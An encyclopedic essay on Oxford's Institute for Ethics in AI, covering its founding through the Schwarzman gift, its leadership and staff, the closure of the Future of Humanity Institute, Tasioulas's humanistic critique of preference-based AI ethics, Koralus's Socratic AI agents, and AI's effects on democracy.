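# Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and the Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities

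## How the Institute was founded, funded and led

The Institute for Ethics in AI at the University of Oxford studies the moral questions raised by artificial intelligence, such as whether armies should ever deploy autonomous weapons and what happens to privacy, work and democratic government as software takes over more decisions. It belongs to the university's Faculty of Philosophy, but lawyers, computer scientists and social scientists also work at the Institute. Oxford announced the Institute in 2019 as part of a £150 million gift from the American financier Stephen Schwarzman. Since 2025 it has occupied part of the Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities, which the gift helped to pay for.

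The moral and legal philosopher John Tasioulas was the Institute's first director, from October 2020 to September 2025. He and his colleagues set out an ethics of AI that recognises many values and gives prominence to democracy and human rights. The same faculty also housed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 and which closed in 2024. FHI was known for its work on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying most of humanity's potential. It also helped to develop longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority.

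### The Schwarzman gift

The gift was mainly for a building. The University of Oxford's announcement of 19 June 2019, *The Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities* (2019), described a new home for its humanities faculties, with a library and space for exhibitions and performances. Times Higher Education's *Oxford receives £150 million gift to study humanities and AI* (2019) also put the humanities centre first and described the new institute for the ethics of AI as something it would house. Hellard, in *Oxford University accepts £150m for AI ethics research*, instead presented the whole sum as money to build an AI ethics institute, which would have given readers a badly inflated idea of the Institute's budget. Tasioulas later explained in *Interview with John Tasioulas*, on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), that the donation was meant to bring nearly all of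 Oxford's humanities departments under one roof, alongside the Institute and a cultural programme of music, theatre and poetry.

Schwarzman has since added to the gift. The University of Oxford's *Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities opens in Oxford* puts his total support at £185 million but does not break the figure down, so the Institute's share remains unknown.

Schwarzman talked more about AI than about buildings. He told the BBC, in remarks that Hellard quotes, that governments were "utterly unprepared" for the technology and would have to rely on universities to think it through. He had already given $350 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for work on computing and AI. But the idea for the Oxford institute came from inside the university. The computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt led the original proposal, and according to Blackstone, Oxford approached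 Schwarzman.

Critics of the donation objected mainly to Blackstone, the investment firm that Schwarzman co-founded and runs. *Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities opens*, an article in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, recounts the dispute. Shortly before the donation, a UN report had singled out the firm for its contribution to the global housing crisis. Twenty-seven Oxford academics signed an open letter against taking the money, which they called "the proceeds of the exploitation and disenfranchisement of vulnerable people". They also said that Schwarzman was seeking to legitimise such practices by associating himself with universities like MIT, Yale and now Oxford.

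Schwarzman gave $33.5 million to groups supporting Republicans in the 2020 election cycle, and in 2024 he announced that he would donate to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. He had also briefly chaired an advisory forum for Trump, according to Cherwell's *New humanities faculty building to open in 2025*.

Oxford answered that a committee reviews all significant new donors and can take legal, ethical and reputational issues into account. It added that donors have no influence over how academics do their research or what they conclude. Blackstone called much of the reporting on its housing business inaccurate. It pointed to Sage Homes, an affordable housing provider it set up in England, and to a commitment of about £4 billion for more than 20,000 homes.

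The assurance about research matters for an institute that makes ethical judgements, but it does not address the signatories' complaint. They objected to the source of the money and to Oxford lending the donor its good name, and those objections would stand even if Schwarzman took no interest in the Institute's research. The committee's review is more relevant, but the university did not explain how the committee weighed Blackstone's record in the statements that Cherwell printed.

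### The first team

In 2020 the university appointed seven philosophers, two of them doctoral students, as the Institute's first academic team. Tasioulas came from King's College London, where he directed a centre for politics, philosophy and law, and had earlier taught at Oxford for 12 years. *Inaugural academic team appointed to Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI*, an announcement from TORCH, Oxford's humanities research centre, names Carissa Véliz and Milo Phillips-Brown as associate professors. Véliz was already at Oxford and was about to publish *Privacy Is Power*, a book on the importance of privacy to democracy and freedom. Phillips-Brown came from MIT. The two postdoctoral fellows were Ted Lechterman, from the Hertie School in Berlin, and Carina Prunkl, from FHI, another Oxford institute.

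Véliz said at the time that the team wanted its research to be "completely independent from the pressures of Big Tech". Tasioulas was concerned about quality, and complained in an interview with Pickles (2020), *John Tasioulas on Ethics in AI*, that too much of what passed for AI ethics was buzzwords or a rehash of corporate governance language. He saw bioethics as both a model and a warning, and said its outstanding figures had drawn on a deeper training in moral and political philosophy. He noted that no philosopher had been involved in a recent House of Lords report on AI, whereas philosophers had once been active in government reports on censorship, IVF and gambling. He knew of no other centre so strongly embedded in philosophy, and he thought everything else he wanted to do would depend on getting "serious intellectual buy-in" from the rest of Oxford.

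The Institute launched publicly on 16 February 2021 with an online panel. According to the University of Oxford's *Institute for Ethics in AI*, more than 1,300 people watched Tasioulas chair a discussion between Shadbolt and two political theorists, Joshua Cohen of Apple University and Hélène Landemore of Yale.

How Oxford set up the Institute's posts probably mattered more to its future than the launch did. University research centres often rely on "soft money", grants that pay for staff for only a few years. Tasioulas told the Blog of the APA that the Institute's members instead held established positions, which he said left them free to follow the problems that gripped them and made them genuine peers of Oxford's other philosophers. The plan was for five posts at associate professor or professor level. At the time of the interview, the Institute had filled three, one of them with Ekaterina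 Hertog, a social scientist who studies AI and domestic work. It was advertising a fourth for a moral philosopher, and Tasioulas expected the fifth to go to law or political science.

In the same interview he described a network with philosophers at the Australian National University, Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Toronto. It was meant to help attract bright graduate students, who would hesitate to enter the field unless they could see careers in it. No single university could offer enough of those careers.

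### The move into the Schwarzman Centre

The Institute spent its first five years without the building promised as part of Schwarzman's gift. Construction began in February 2023, and the Schwarzman Centre opened to staff and students in October 2025, with a public programme of performances and exhibitions to follow in April 2026. It stands in the Radcliffe Observatory Quarter, north of the city centre. Architecture Today describes it as the largest single building project the university has undertaken, with more than 25,300 square metres and nearly 1,000 rooms. Hopkins Architects designed it around a domed atrium called the Great Hall.

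The building houses seven faculties that previously worked from 26 locations: English, history, linguistics, modern languages, music, philosophy, and theology and religion. The Oxford Internet Institute, whose social scientists study digital technology, is there too, along with a new humanities library, a 500-seat concert hall and a 250-seat theatre. A research centre on modern slavery and human rights was also due to move in.

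The move brought the Institute into the same building as the rest of its faculty, with an events centre on the ground floor, which is open to the public. This suits the ambition Tasioulas described to Pickles in 2020 of holding events where members of the public would feel free to come and argue. When it announced the move, the Institute promised lectures, policy roundtables and workshops for practitioners, and invited partners from business and government as well as journalists and civil society.

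### The change of director

Tasioulas had stepped down by the time the building opened. Leiter Reports' *Sexual harassment at Oxford (a continuing saga, alas)* (2025), a post on a philosophy blog, says he left to return to his native Australia. The post discusses a Bloomberg investigation, published in November 2025, into Oxford's handling of harassment complaints, and Tasioulas is the only philosopher it identifies from that investigation. He denies the allegations and has said that he will take legal action. Leiter Reports does not describe the allegations and reports no finding against him. *Bloomberg investigation sparks scrutiny over Oxford’s handling of sexual misconduct* (2025), in the student newspaper Cherwell, reports that the university rejected any suggestion that it tolerates harassment and told the newspaper that it could not comment on individual cases.

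The Institute for Ethics in AI announced in *Professor Edward Harcourt MBE appointed Director* that Edward Harcourt would succeed as interim director for a 12-month term, but gave no reason for the change. Harcourt is a professor of philosophy and a fellow of Keble College who works on the boundary between ethics and the philosophy of mind. From 2018 to 2022 he was a director at the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a public funding body, where he helped to develop a national programme on responsible AI. He said little about changing the Institute's direction, and promised to build closer relations with computer science, government and private enterprise while keeping the research independent.

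If Harcourt's 12 months began when Tasioulas left in September 2025, they were due to end in the autumn of 2026. By August 2026 the Institute had dropped the word "interim" and listed him on its team page as Director. The University of Oxford's *Professor Edward Harcourt*, a profile from the same summer, also calls him Director. Most likely, Oxford has extended or confirmed his appointment and he remains in charge, though the team page gives no new term.

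### The Institute today

The staff now extends well beyond the original seven philosophers. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Institute team* page lists Harcourt in senior management with two people whose work falls outside philosophy's usual subjects. Caroline Green, the director of research, works on AI and human rights in health and social care, and Shadbolt, now Distinguished Senior Scientist, heads the work on human-centred AI. Below them are Véliz, Hertog and Philipp Koralus, a philosopher who studies reason and agency. Raphaël Millière studies the cognitive abilities and limits of AI systems, and Emma Curran works on risk and on obligations to people in the far future. Ignacio Cofone holds the law post that Tasioulas had in mind, as Professor of Law and Regulation of AI, jointly with the Faculty of Law.

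Six postdoctoral fellows work on criminal justice, the regulation of high-risk AI, trust, artificial minds, children's agency, and the moral responsibility of groups made up of people and machines. Of the eight graduate scholars, three are studying for doctorates in philosophy, three in computer science, one in law and one in population health. Philosophers are still the largest group among the senior academics, but a new student working on the ethics of AI could easily have a computer scientist as supervisor.

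Of the five named members of the 2020 team, only Véliz is still listed on the team page, although Prunkl works with a current fellow on a project about children and AI.

Two newer ventures operate within the Institute. Koralus directs the older one, the Human-Centered AI Lab. *New “Human-Centered AI Lab” at Oxford* (2024), a report on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, describes the lab's aim as getting philosophers and technologists to turn philosophical concepts into open-source software and AI systems. The Cosmos Institute, founded by the AI entrepreneur Brendan McCord, funds the lab. Koralus's chair is named after McCord.

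This money comes from someone in the AI business, which is in slight tension with Véliz's hope of independence from Big Tech. An entrepreneur's foundation is very different from Google, and the university's rule that donors may not influence research applies here as it does to Schwarzman. But the Institute now depends on private wealth beyond the original gift.

The other venture is the Accelerator Fellowship Programme, which Green leads. Harcourt wrote about its launch in a post on the Institute's *AI Ethics at Oxford Blog* dated 3 March 2025. The programme brings in outsiders for projects meant to produce practical solutions. Its senior fellows include Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's first digital minister, Marietje Schaake, who works on the power of technology companies over democracy, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In May 2025 it held a workshop at Westminster on AI and the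 creative industries, where participants discussed copyright and how to trace where material comes from. It is unclear who funds the programme.

Green's other work has a similar focus. In March 2025 an Oxford project on generative AI in social care held a summit for 150 people, including researchers, people with experience of care and representatives of care workers' organisations. The minister for social care spoke at it. Green then led a white paper written with participants. The Institute still does philosophical research, but this work is quite different from what Tasioulas first described, which was an institute built around five professorial posts.

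### The Future of Humanity Institute

FHI had a much less secure start. Oxford set it up in 2005 for an initial three years, according to its closing statement (Future of Humanity Institute, 2024). Bostrom gathered philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists to work on very large questions about the future of civilisation, and tried to shield them from ordinary academic pressures. The institute lasted 19 years. Its members wrote on human extinction, the safety and governance of AI, biological weapons and pandemics, and stranger topics such as why no one has found extraterrestrial life. By its own account, FHI helped start longtermism, the study of AI alignment, and effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and effort do the most good.

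Its money came partly from outside donors, including Elon Musk (404 Media, *Institute that pioneered AI existential risk research shuts down*).

Like the Institute for Ethics in AI, FHI belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, but its relationship with the Faculty deteriorated. In its statement, FHI described "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty. From 2020 the Faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring. In late 2023 it decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. A landing page and a four-paragraph statement replaced its website that day, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

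FHI's staff have been blunter elsewhere. Anders Sandberg, a former senior research fellow, described "a gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy" in FHI's final report, as quoted in the Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*. Bostrom spoke of a "pressure to conform", according to Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*.

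The university has said much less. It called the closure a "difficult decision", thanked the researchers for an important contribution, and said that others at Oxford were likely to continue working in the field. *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, reproduces this reply, which Daily Nous had obtained, and describes it as a non-statement. The description is fair, because the reply gives no reason for the closure. The bureaucratic explanation therefore comes from one side of the dispute. The freeze and the lapsed contracts are more specific claims, and they would be enough to close an institute whose researchers needed renewals to stay. Tasioulas's colleagues in established posts were far less exposed to such decisions.

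The two institutes overlapped in the Faculty for about three and a half years, from Tasioulas's arrival in October 2020 to April 2024. FHI's closing statement contains no evidence that the Faculty closed it to make way for the newer institute, although the freeze on FHI also dates from 2020. In the statement, FHI blames the Faculty's administration and does not mention the Institute for Ethics in AI. The list of key papers that FHI published alongside it includes a 2021 article on AI ethics by Prunkl and colleagues, which came out after Prunkl's appointment to the newer institute.

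## The case for a humanistic ethics of AI

*Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (Tasioulas, 2022), an essay in the journal *Daedalus*, begins with two old questions: what a good life is, and what people owe to one another, to animals and perhaps to nature. Anyone who decides to build or use an AI system answers them in some way, if only by assuming that health or security is worth having. Tasioulas thinks that people in AI often do this without noticing, because their idea of what ethics covers is too narrow.

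### A narrowed idea of ethics

Much writing on AI presents ethics as a matter of fairness, meaning whether a system treats some people worse than others. Facial recognition that works badly on darker-skinned faces is unfair in this sense, and Tasioulas considers such problems vitally important. But even if a developer fixed the bias completely, there would still be a question of whether anyone should deploy facial recognition at all, given people's right to privacy. Similarly, using unbiased software to rank job applications might still be disrespectful to every applicant.

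He also objects to treating ethics as guidance for individuals only, since justice applies to institutions as well as to persons. Supposing that ethics concerns only unenforceable standards is a mistake with larger practical consequences. In their white paper *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, the Stanford classicist Josiah Ober and Tasioulas (2024) accuse the technology industry of equating ethics with self-regulation. A company that accepts this view can support ethics while opposing regulation. For them, whether to ban a use of facial recognition by law is as much an ethical question as whether to buy a social robot to keep an elderly mother company.

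Some critics of the industry also accept the narrow idea of ethics. Kate Crawford, founder of the AI Now Institute, has urged people to focus less on ethics and more on power. Tasioulas answers that her case against concentrated power rests on equality, justice and democracy, which are either ethical values or need ethical arguments to defend them.

The white paper gives an example of how easily people reduce ethics to a list of restrictions. Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, gave a lecture at Oxford on AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins, and described how it might help with malaria vaccines and plastic waste. Near the end he said he would turn to ethical issues, such as privacy. Ober and Tasioulas reply that he had been discussing ethics from the start, because health and scientific understanding are among the things that make AI worth developing. They find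 it less convincing when governments describe the benefits of AI as growth and innovation. Selling addictive drugs can produce growth, so it matters what is growing and who gains from it.

### Preferences and the Roman arena

Tasioulas most wants to displace preference utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences, added together. He suspects it is close to the default among leading figures in AI. It suits people who work with data and think of rationality as optimisation, since it turns ethics into predicting what people want and finding the action that gives them most of it. His example is *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about how to keep control of machines more capable than people. As Tasioulas reads it, Russell takes this theory for granted and barely registers that philosophers dispute it. He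 argues that governments reach a similar view through economics, by using wealth as a measurable stand-in for satisfied preferences, and then neglect goods that markets supply badly, such as access to justice.

The part of this diagnosis about preferences has independent support. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a critique of how researchers try to make AI systems act on human values, also describes the preference-based approach as dominant in theory and practice. But a developer can train a system on people's preferences without believing that morality consists in maximising their sum. There is less evidence that utilitarianism itself is dominant, though according to Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Russell used a talk at the Institute in February 2025 to raise the concern that many AI researchers make utilitarian assumptions without saying so.

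Tasioulas's main objection concerns rights. He asks why we shouldn't feed a few Christians to the lions if enough bloodthirsty Romans would prefer it. Suppose that 50,000 spectators each gain 1 unit of satisfaction and 10 victims each lose 1,000. The spectators gain 50,000 units in total and the victims lose 10,000, so the simple theory makes the killing a duty, with a net gain of 40,000 units. Counting each death as a loss of 10,000 units would reverse the result, but only until the audience passed 100,000. As long as a life has a finite weight on the same scale as the spectators' pleasure, a large enough crowd can outweigh it.

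One reply is to stop counting cruel preferences. In slides for a talk, *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2019) proposed to "zero out" sadism, pride and envy. The spectators' gain then counts for nothing, and the total favours the victims. But a crowd's preferences can outweigh a few lives without being cruel. Suppose the 10 victims were labourers who would certainly die building a stadium, and the 50,000 Romans merely liked chariot races. Nobody's preference is sadistic, yet the total still favours the crowd. Deciding which preferences to exclude is also a moral judgement, and it cannot come from the preferences themselves.

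Other utilitarians count only informed preferences, the ones people would have if they knew the facts and reasoned well. The economist John Harsanyi held this view in the 1970s and also excluded malicious preferences. Rule utilitarians ask which general rules would have the best results if everyone accepted them. These would surely include a rule against killing people for entertainment, since nobody could feel safe without it. Such a rule gives the victims a right, but the right still depends on a calculation of overall results, and Tasioulas thinks of rights as barriers against such calculations.

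He acknowledges that philosophers have "patched-up" versions of the theory but does not examine them, so the arena example refutes only the simple version. Russell himself does not hold consistently to the simple version. In an exchange that Gardels reports in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell says that one person's right to life "trumps" another's religious belief that requires killing. Most people would agree, but he does not explain how the right follows from adding up preferences.

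Tasioulas also doubts that preferences deserve so much authority. They may come from prejudice or false information, or people may have learned to want little because they live under oppression. Philosophers far from the humanistic camp share this doubt. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, published by Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, Dale and Saad argue from humanity's moral record that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. They add that it is not obvious what to align AI with instead.

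### What Russell's uncertain machines can answer

Russell's proposal in *Human Compatible* was mainly about control, and Tasioulas says little about how it works. Russell restates it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* as three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it is uncertain at first what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

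The uncertainty makes the machine defer to its user. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an action has a 60 per cent chance of benefiting the user by 10 units and a 40 per cent chance of harming them by 10, as far as the machine can tell. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 minus 4, or 2 units. Switching itself off is worth nothing. If the machine waits, the user, who knows whether the action is good or bad, will allow it if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 6. The machine therefore has a reason to ask first and to let the user switch it off. The argument depends on the user knowing better than the machine what is good for them. *If We Succeed* (Russell 2022), published in the same issue of Daedalus as Tasioulas's essay, discusses the difficulties that arise when people act irrationally or their preferences change.

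This is a serious answer to the fear that a machine will pursue the wrong goal very efficiently. It does not answer the arena objection, because the machine's goal is still to satisfy people's wants, even though it is uncertain what those wants are. The problem would be just as bad if the machine had exact information about how much the Romans enjoyed the lions.

Russell might reply that he never offered a moral theory. In a passage of the book that Gardels quotes, he says he wants machines that "give me the right pizza and don't accidentally destroy the human race". On this reading, preference satisfaction is a specification for a useful machine, and much of Tasioulas's criticism does not apply. This defence works reasonably well for a machine with one user. But a machine whose actions affect many people has to weigh their preferences against each other, and that requires a moral theory,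 whether or not the designer wants one. Russell recognises this and lists "the preferences of evil individuals" among the unsolved problems.

### Many values and no single best answer

Tasioulas calls his alternative a humanistic ethics. In his view, ethics involves many values, how people reach decisions matters as well as what they decide, and participation is central.

He thinks that a good life can contain achievement, understanding, friendship and play, that morality includes justice, charity and the common good, and that none of these values can be reduced to another. He is therefore as suspicious of basing AI ethics on any other single concept as he is of basing it on preferences. Human rights cannot be the whole of AI ethics, because AI damages the environment in ways that go beyond human interests, and because mercy matters even though nobody has a right to it. Trustworthiness cannot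 be the whole of it either, since a trustworthy system is one that respects other, more basic values.

Tasioulas denies that there is always a correct exchange rate between plural values, which would let an optimiser trade them off with little trouble. He holds that values can be incommensurable, meaning that they may conflict so that no option is best, even though some options are clearly worse than others. His example is the choice of an occupation. Teaching may be a better field for someone than surgery, but there need not be a single best profession for them, only a shortlist in which none is worse than another.

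A standard test in philosophy suggests that the careers on such a shortlist are not exactly equal. Suppose that teaching and journalism are both on it, and the teacher's salary rises by £500 a year. Teaching is now slightly better than it was, so if the two careers had been exactly equal, teaching would now be better than journalism. Most people facing the choice would not think that £500 had settled it. Giving each career a single score cannot reproduce this pattern, because if the scores were equal, any improvement would decide the choice. A program that maximises a score will still pick a career, but its choice will depend on relative weights that its designer invented.

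A critic can say that one career is better and the person does not yet know which. Russell's machines would treat the hesitation this way, as ignorance to reduce by gathering more evidence about preferences. Tasioulas thinks that in some cases there is nothing more to find out. The test alone cannot show which explanation is right, but people often still hesitate when they know both careers well, which somewhat supports Tasioulas's view.

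Russell has a separate answer to the charge that his approach flattens human values. He told Gardels that a machine maximising everyone's total utility would automatically respect plural values, because it would follow Chinese preferences where its actions affected only Chinese people and American preferences where they affected only Americans. This answer deals with differences between people, each with a complete set of preferences that the machine can score and add. It does not address the conflicts without a best resolution that Tasioulas finds within a single person's life.

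In their book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein criticise unwanted variation in human judgement and discuss bail as a matter of predicting who will abscond or reoffend. Tasioulas points out that a judge also has to consider how serious the charge is and how detention would affect the defendant's dependants. Two judges who weigh these factors differently may both be reasonable, so some of what looks like noise may be acceptable variation.

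When values conflict, the humanistic answer is to discard the options that are worse and choose freely among the rest. This is attractive for individuals, and Tasioulas sees such choices as part of how people form their characters, which is one reason to leave them to humans. It is less attractive in criminal sentencing, where one prisoner could get a sentence twice as long as another who did the same thing. Tasioulas concedes that consistency matters too, and says there may be no single best way to balance it against a judge's freedom. He also gives no general method for finding the limits of the acceptable options. Ober and Tasioulas rely here on practical wisdom, a trained judgement that no set of rules can replace. Good judges plausibly have it, but it is hard for others to check. Ober and Tasioulas acknowledge that Jeremy Bentham wanted to minimise judgement because it let "sinister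 interests" bias decisions.

Incommensurability is an argument against reducing such decisions to one score, not against using AI in them. A designer could build software that rules out the bad options and leaves a person with a shortlist.

The concern for procedures is another reason to keep people involved, even where a correct answer exists. Most patients want the most accurate cancer diagnosis and do not much mind whether a doctor or a machine produces it. Criminal sentencing seems different to Tasioulas. A robot judge might pass a less biased sentence, but the defendant would lose the reciprocity of being judged by a fellow citizen who can give intelligible reasons and be held accountable. He and Ober develop this idea in their proposal for a right to a human decision.

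Tasioulas argues that taking part matters because a good life consists largely of successful activity. In his example, a government that put a happiness drug in the water supply would not give people good lives, however content they felt. This is a better objection to pleasure-based theories of well-being than to preference utilitarianism, since most people would prefer real achievements to drugged contentment and the drug would leave that preference unsatisfied. The idea is more convincing when he applies it to work. If AI removed large numbers of jobs, a universal basic income would replace the wages but not the achievement, so he would rather AI improved people's work than eliminated it. He values democratic participation for similar reasons.

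### Aristotle and the meaning of intelligence

The white paper grounds these ideas in Aristotle. It was the centrepiece of the Lyceum Project, which Ober and Tasioulas announced in *Why AI Needs Aristotle* in May 2024, ahead of an event in Athens near the site of Aristotle's school. They start from the view that humans are by nature rational, social animals who communicate through language, and that they flourish by exercising these capacities well in a community.

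This leads to a complaint about how many AI researchers define "intelligence". They count an agent as intelligent if it is good at achieving its goals, whatever those goals are. By this standard, a machine that wiped out humanity to make more paper clips could be superintelligent, and a serial killer could show flawless intelligence. Ober and Tasioulas say that Aristotle called this ability "cleverness" and treated it as only one part of practical reason. A wise person also asks whether a goal is worth pursuing and which means are morally acceptable.

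Russell quotes a line from the *Nicomachean Ethics*, "We deliberate not about ends, but about means", as an early statement of the goal-achieving view. The line is genuine, but the same work distinguishes cleverness from practical wisdom, so it is poor evidence that Aristotle thought reason was only skill in choosing means. Russell's argument does not depend on Aristotle, though, because a merely clever machine can still do enormous harm, and calling it unintelligent would not make it safer. The richer definition matters more for deciding what to delegate, since a system that cannot question its goals should not set them.

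In their white paper, Ober and Tasioulas conclude that AI systems should be "intelligent tools" that help people exercise their own abilities. They draw a warning from Aristotle's defence of slavery, which imagined a class of people intelligent enough to carry out complex tasks but unable to reason about what is good. Aristotle admitted that observers could not reliably tell such people from anyone else. Ober and Tasioulas argue that if engineers built machines with reason like ours, using them as tools would repeat his mistake, so it would be better not to build them.

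It is unclear how much the argument depends on Aristotle. The two philosophers reject his views on slavery and women, his ranking of contemplation above other lives and his illiberal policies on the family, and they add a modern commitment to individual freedom. They defend these changes as ordinary revisions of a sound framework in the light of experience. But someone could accept nearly everything in the Daedalus essay without believing that ethics rests on a universal human nature. That foundation mainly adds an account of why some activities are good for people whether or not they want them, and many liberals would not want a state to act on such an account.

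### Koralus and the Socratic machine

The Cosmos Institute, which funds Koralus's Human-Centered AI Lab, also supported the white paper. Koralus is as worried as Ober and Tasioulas about machines steering human choices, but he wants to build a different kind of machine. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) argues that people face a dilemma because modern life presents more decisions than they can handle. Those who refuse help from AI may become ineffective and lose agency, while those who accept it may lose autonomy, because the priorities behind their choices will no longer be their own. He calls this loss of autonomy "autocomplete for life".

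His main target is the nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves the options the same, such as enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. Cass Sunstein, who helped develop the idea, argues that nudges are inevitable because every choice has to be presented somehow. Koralus replies that this uses the word too broadly. Every city has a street layout, but it would be odd to infer that urban planning is inevitable, since nobody planned the layouts of some old cities.

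In his view, AI makes the problem worse because it can tailor nudges to each person and extend them to almost any decision. People can argue in public about a warning label on a fizzy drink because everyone sees the same one, but if each person gets a different nudge, they have no shared experience to argue about. A central system would also build in one model of how the world works, and people would have fewer chances to discover by trial and error that the model was wrong.

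Koralus's remedy comes from Socrates. A good question can change a person's mind while leaving the new view their own. He uses a well-known example in which someone who thinks that knowledge is justified true belief considers a person who looks at a stopped watch at noon and correctly concludes that it is noon. Most people decide that this is not knowledge and use their own judgement to revise their definition, no matter who raised the case. Koralus calls the aim of such questioning "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek for questioning. A judgement is in equilibrium if the person would keep it after considering any of an appropriate range of further questions.

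The test explains why some prompts are worse than others. Someone in a hurry who orders fish and vegetables for dinner might make the same choice after long thought. A banner showing what is most popular nearby could lead them to switch for fear of missing out. The banner adds information and removes no options, but it moves them away from what they would choose on reflection. Koralus wants AI agents to act like philosophy tutors, who make sure students face the important questions but leave them free to reach a different conclusion. His practical requirements include strong privacy and user ownership of the system.

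Koralus proposes a design but does not test it. He cites an experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues as an early sign that the goal is realistic. In it, conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. That result shows that AI can change minds, but a skilled propagandist can do that too. It is harder to show that the change is people's own, and the theory has a gap here because, as Koralus admits, nobody can fully settle which questions belong in the appropriate range. A system that chose the questions badly could steer its users while appearing only to ask them questions.

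Koralus and Tasioulas both deny that preferences are fixed data for a machine to read and satisfy, and both think that people can reason about their ends. Koralus also accepts that a tutor and a student may reach different conclusions and both be in equilibrium, which resembles Tasioulas's range of acceptable answers. But Koralus's standard is whether a judgement survives a person's own questioning, while Ober and Tasioulas believe in objective truths about how to live. In their view, a person could pass Koralus's test and still be living badly.

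They also disagree about what AI should be. Ober and Tasioulas want it to be a tool, while Koralus argues that a system can support someone's search for truth only if it seeks truth itself, so it has to be an "epistemic agent" with some independence.

The political difference is larger. Koralus admires markets and science as decentralised systems that correct themselves, a view he links to the economist Friedrich Hayek, and he wants a marketplace in which AI agents compete. Tasioulas worries more about what markets leave out and about the few companies that already dominate AI, and he looks to democratic control. Competition could easily undermine Koralus's aim. He wants agents to compete partly on ease of use and on fit with the user's personality, and customers may well choose an agent that flatters them over one that asks awkward questions. He concedes in a footnote that decentralisation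 does not guarantee incentives for truth-seeking, but does not say who should step in if the market rewards flattery.

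## Democracy and human rights in the Institute's work

Tasioulas wrote his Engelsberg Ideas essay *The classical key to the AI revolution* after Marietje Schaake's book *The Tech Coup* came out in 2024. The essay applies his belief in participation to politics. His model is ancient Athens, where citizens governed directly.

### Two predictions about AI and democracy

Tasioulas thinks many people overstate the danger that AI will destroy democracy by spreading misinformation, trapping voters in echo chambers and talking them into supporting authoritarian populists. He says the evidence shows that people are, if anything, too sceptical of information that conflicts with their existing beliefs. They also vote for ordinary reasons, including their values and their economic position. In the United States, national income grew by 61 per cent between 1980 and 2014, but the poorest half's income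 grew by only 1 per cent, while the top 1 per cent's tripled. He adds that the fear of misinformation may itself be anti-democratic, because democracy requires citizens to regard each other as fit to take part.

The income figures suggest another cause of populism, but misinformation could still contribute to it. Scepticism about unwelcome claims also doesn't protect people from false claims that suit them. Yuval Shany, an international lawyer and former chair of the UN Human Rights Committee who has been a fellow at the Institute, takes the threat more seriously. In his white paper *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill* (Shany, 2025), he describes an "epistemic crisis" in which people can no longer make sense of a world increasingly run by opaque systems. He thinks this weakens their ability to form political preferences rationally.

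The opposite prediction is that AI could improve democracy by collecting every citizen's preferences and finding the option with the most support. Tasioulas has three objections. First, democracy combines people's considered judgements about the common good, which may differ from what they want for themselves. A motorist may prefer free parking but judge that the town should charge for it. Second, even if a system could detect these judgements, people might not have formed them through informed debate with each other as equals. Third, democracy is a way of deciding as well as discussing, and citizens who decide something together are answerable for it.

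A designer could meet the first two objections by letting people debate and then asking for their judgements. The objection about deciding is harder to meet. Even if an opinion poll predicted every election perfectly, few people would accept it as a replacement for voting, because citizens would not have decided anything.

### The five propositions

Tasioulas's first proposition is that classical democracy lies between crude majority rule and liberal democracy. Majority rule is not enough, because citizens also need free political speech, education, and protection from poverty or ill health that would shut them out of politics. But he follows Ober's book *Demopolis* in holding that a democracy need not be liberal. It could keep the death penalty, ban abortion, establish a state religion or outlaw offensive speech. Tasioulas defends democracy because it is better than other systems at delivering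 peace and shared prosperity and at protecting rights, and because it affirms the dignity of citizens by letting them govern themselves. He opposes both populists who count only some citizens as the real people and technocrats who limit the options before citizens can choose.

The second proposition concerns ideas about AI. Companies that want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system matching human abilities across the full range of cognitive tasks, have an incentive to blur the difference between people and machines, for example by calling their products "assistants" and "friends". Tasioulas fears that people who lose sight of their distinctive abilities will also think less of the dignity of citizens. He relies on the claim that language models lack genuine understanding. Philosophers dispute this claim, and it is risky to rely on while the models keep improving. The defence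 of democracy does not need it, because democracies do not give clever people extra votes, so a clever machine is no reason to give citizens less say.

His third proposition is that AI shifts power from states to companies. Companies now control vast amounts of data, maintain digital infrastructure and help to police borders. They also set standards that people have to live by, as when Meta moderates posts or a software firm designs a risk score for bail decisions. Schaake calls this shift a "tech coup". Tasioulas thinks it reinforces the threat from ideas, because people who think little of human judgement will more readily let companies replace it, and powerful companies can spread that attitude. This is the most persuasive part of the essay, since the argument would hold even if AI never became much more capable.

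The fourth proposition is that AI tools could help citizens resist by making mass participation practical. Critics have long objected that modern states are too large for it and that citizens are too busy or badly informed. Tasioulas suggests that AI could tailor information to how each person learns, find the people most affected by a decision and moderate their discussions. It could also help select an advisory council by lot, circulate proposals and measure how many people support each one and how strongly, before a final vote.

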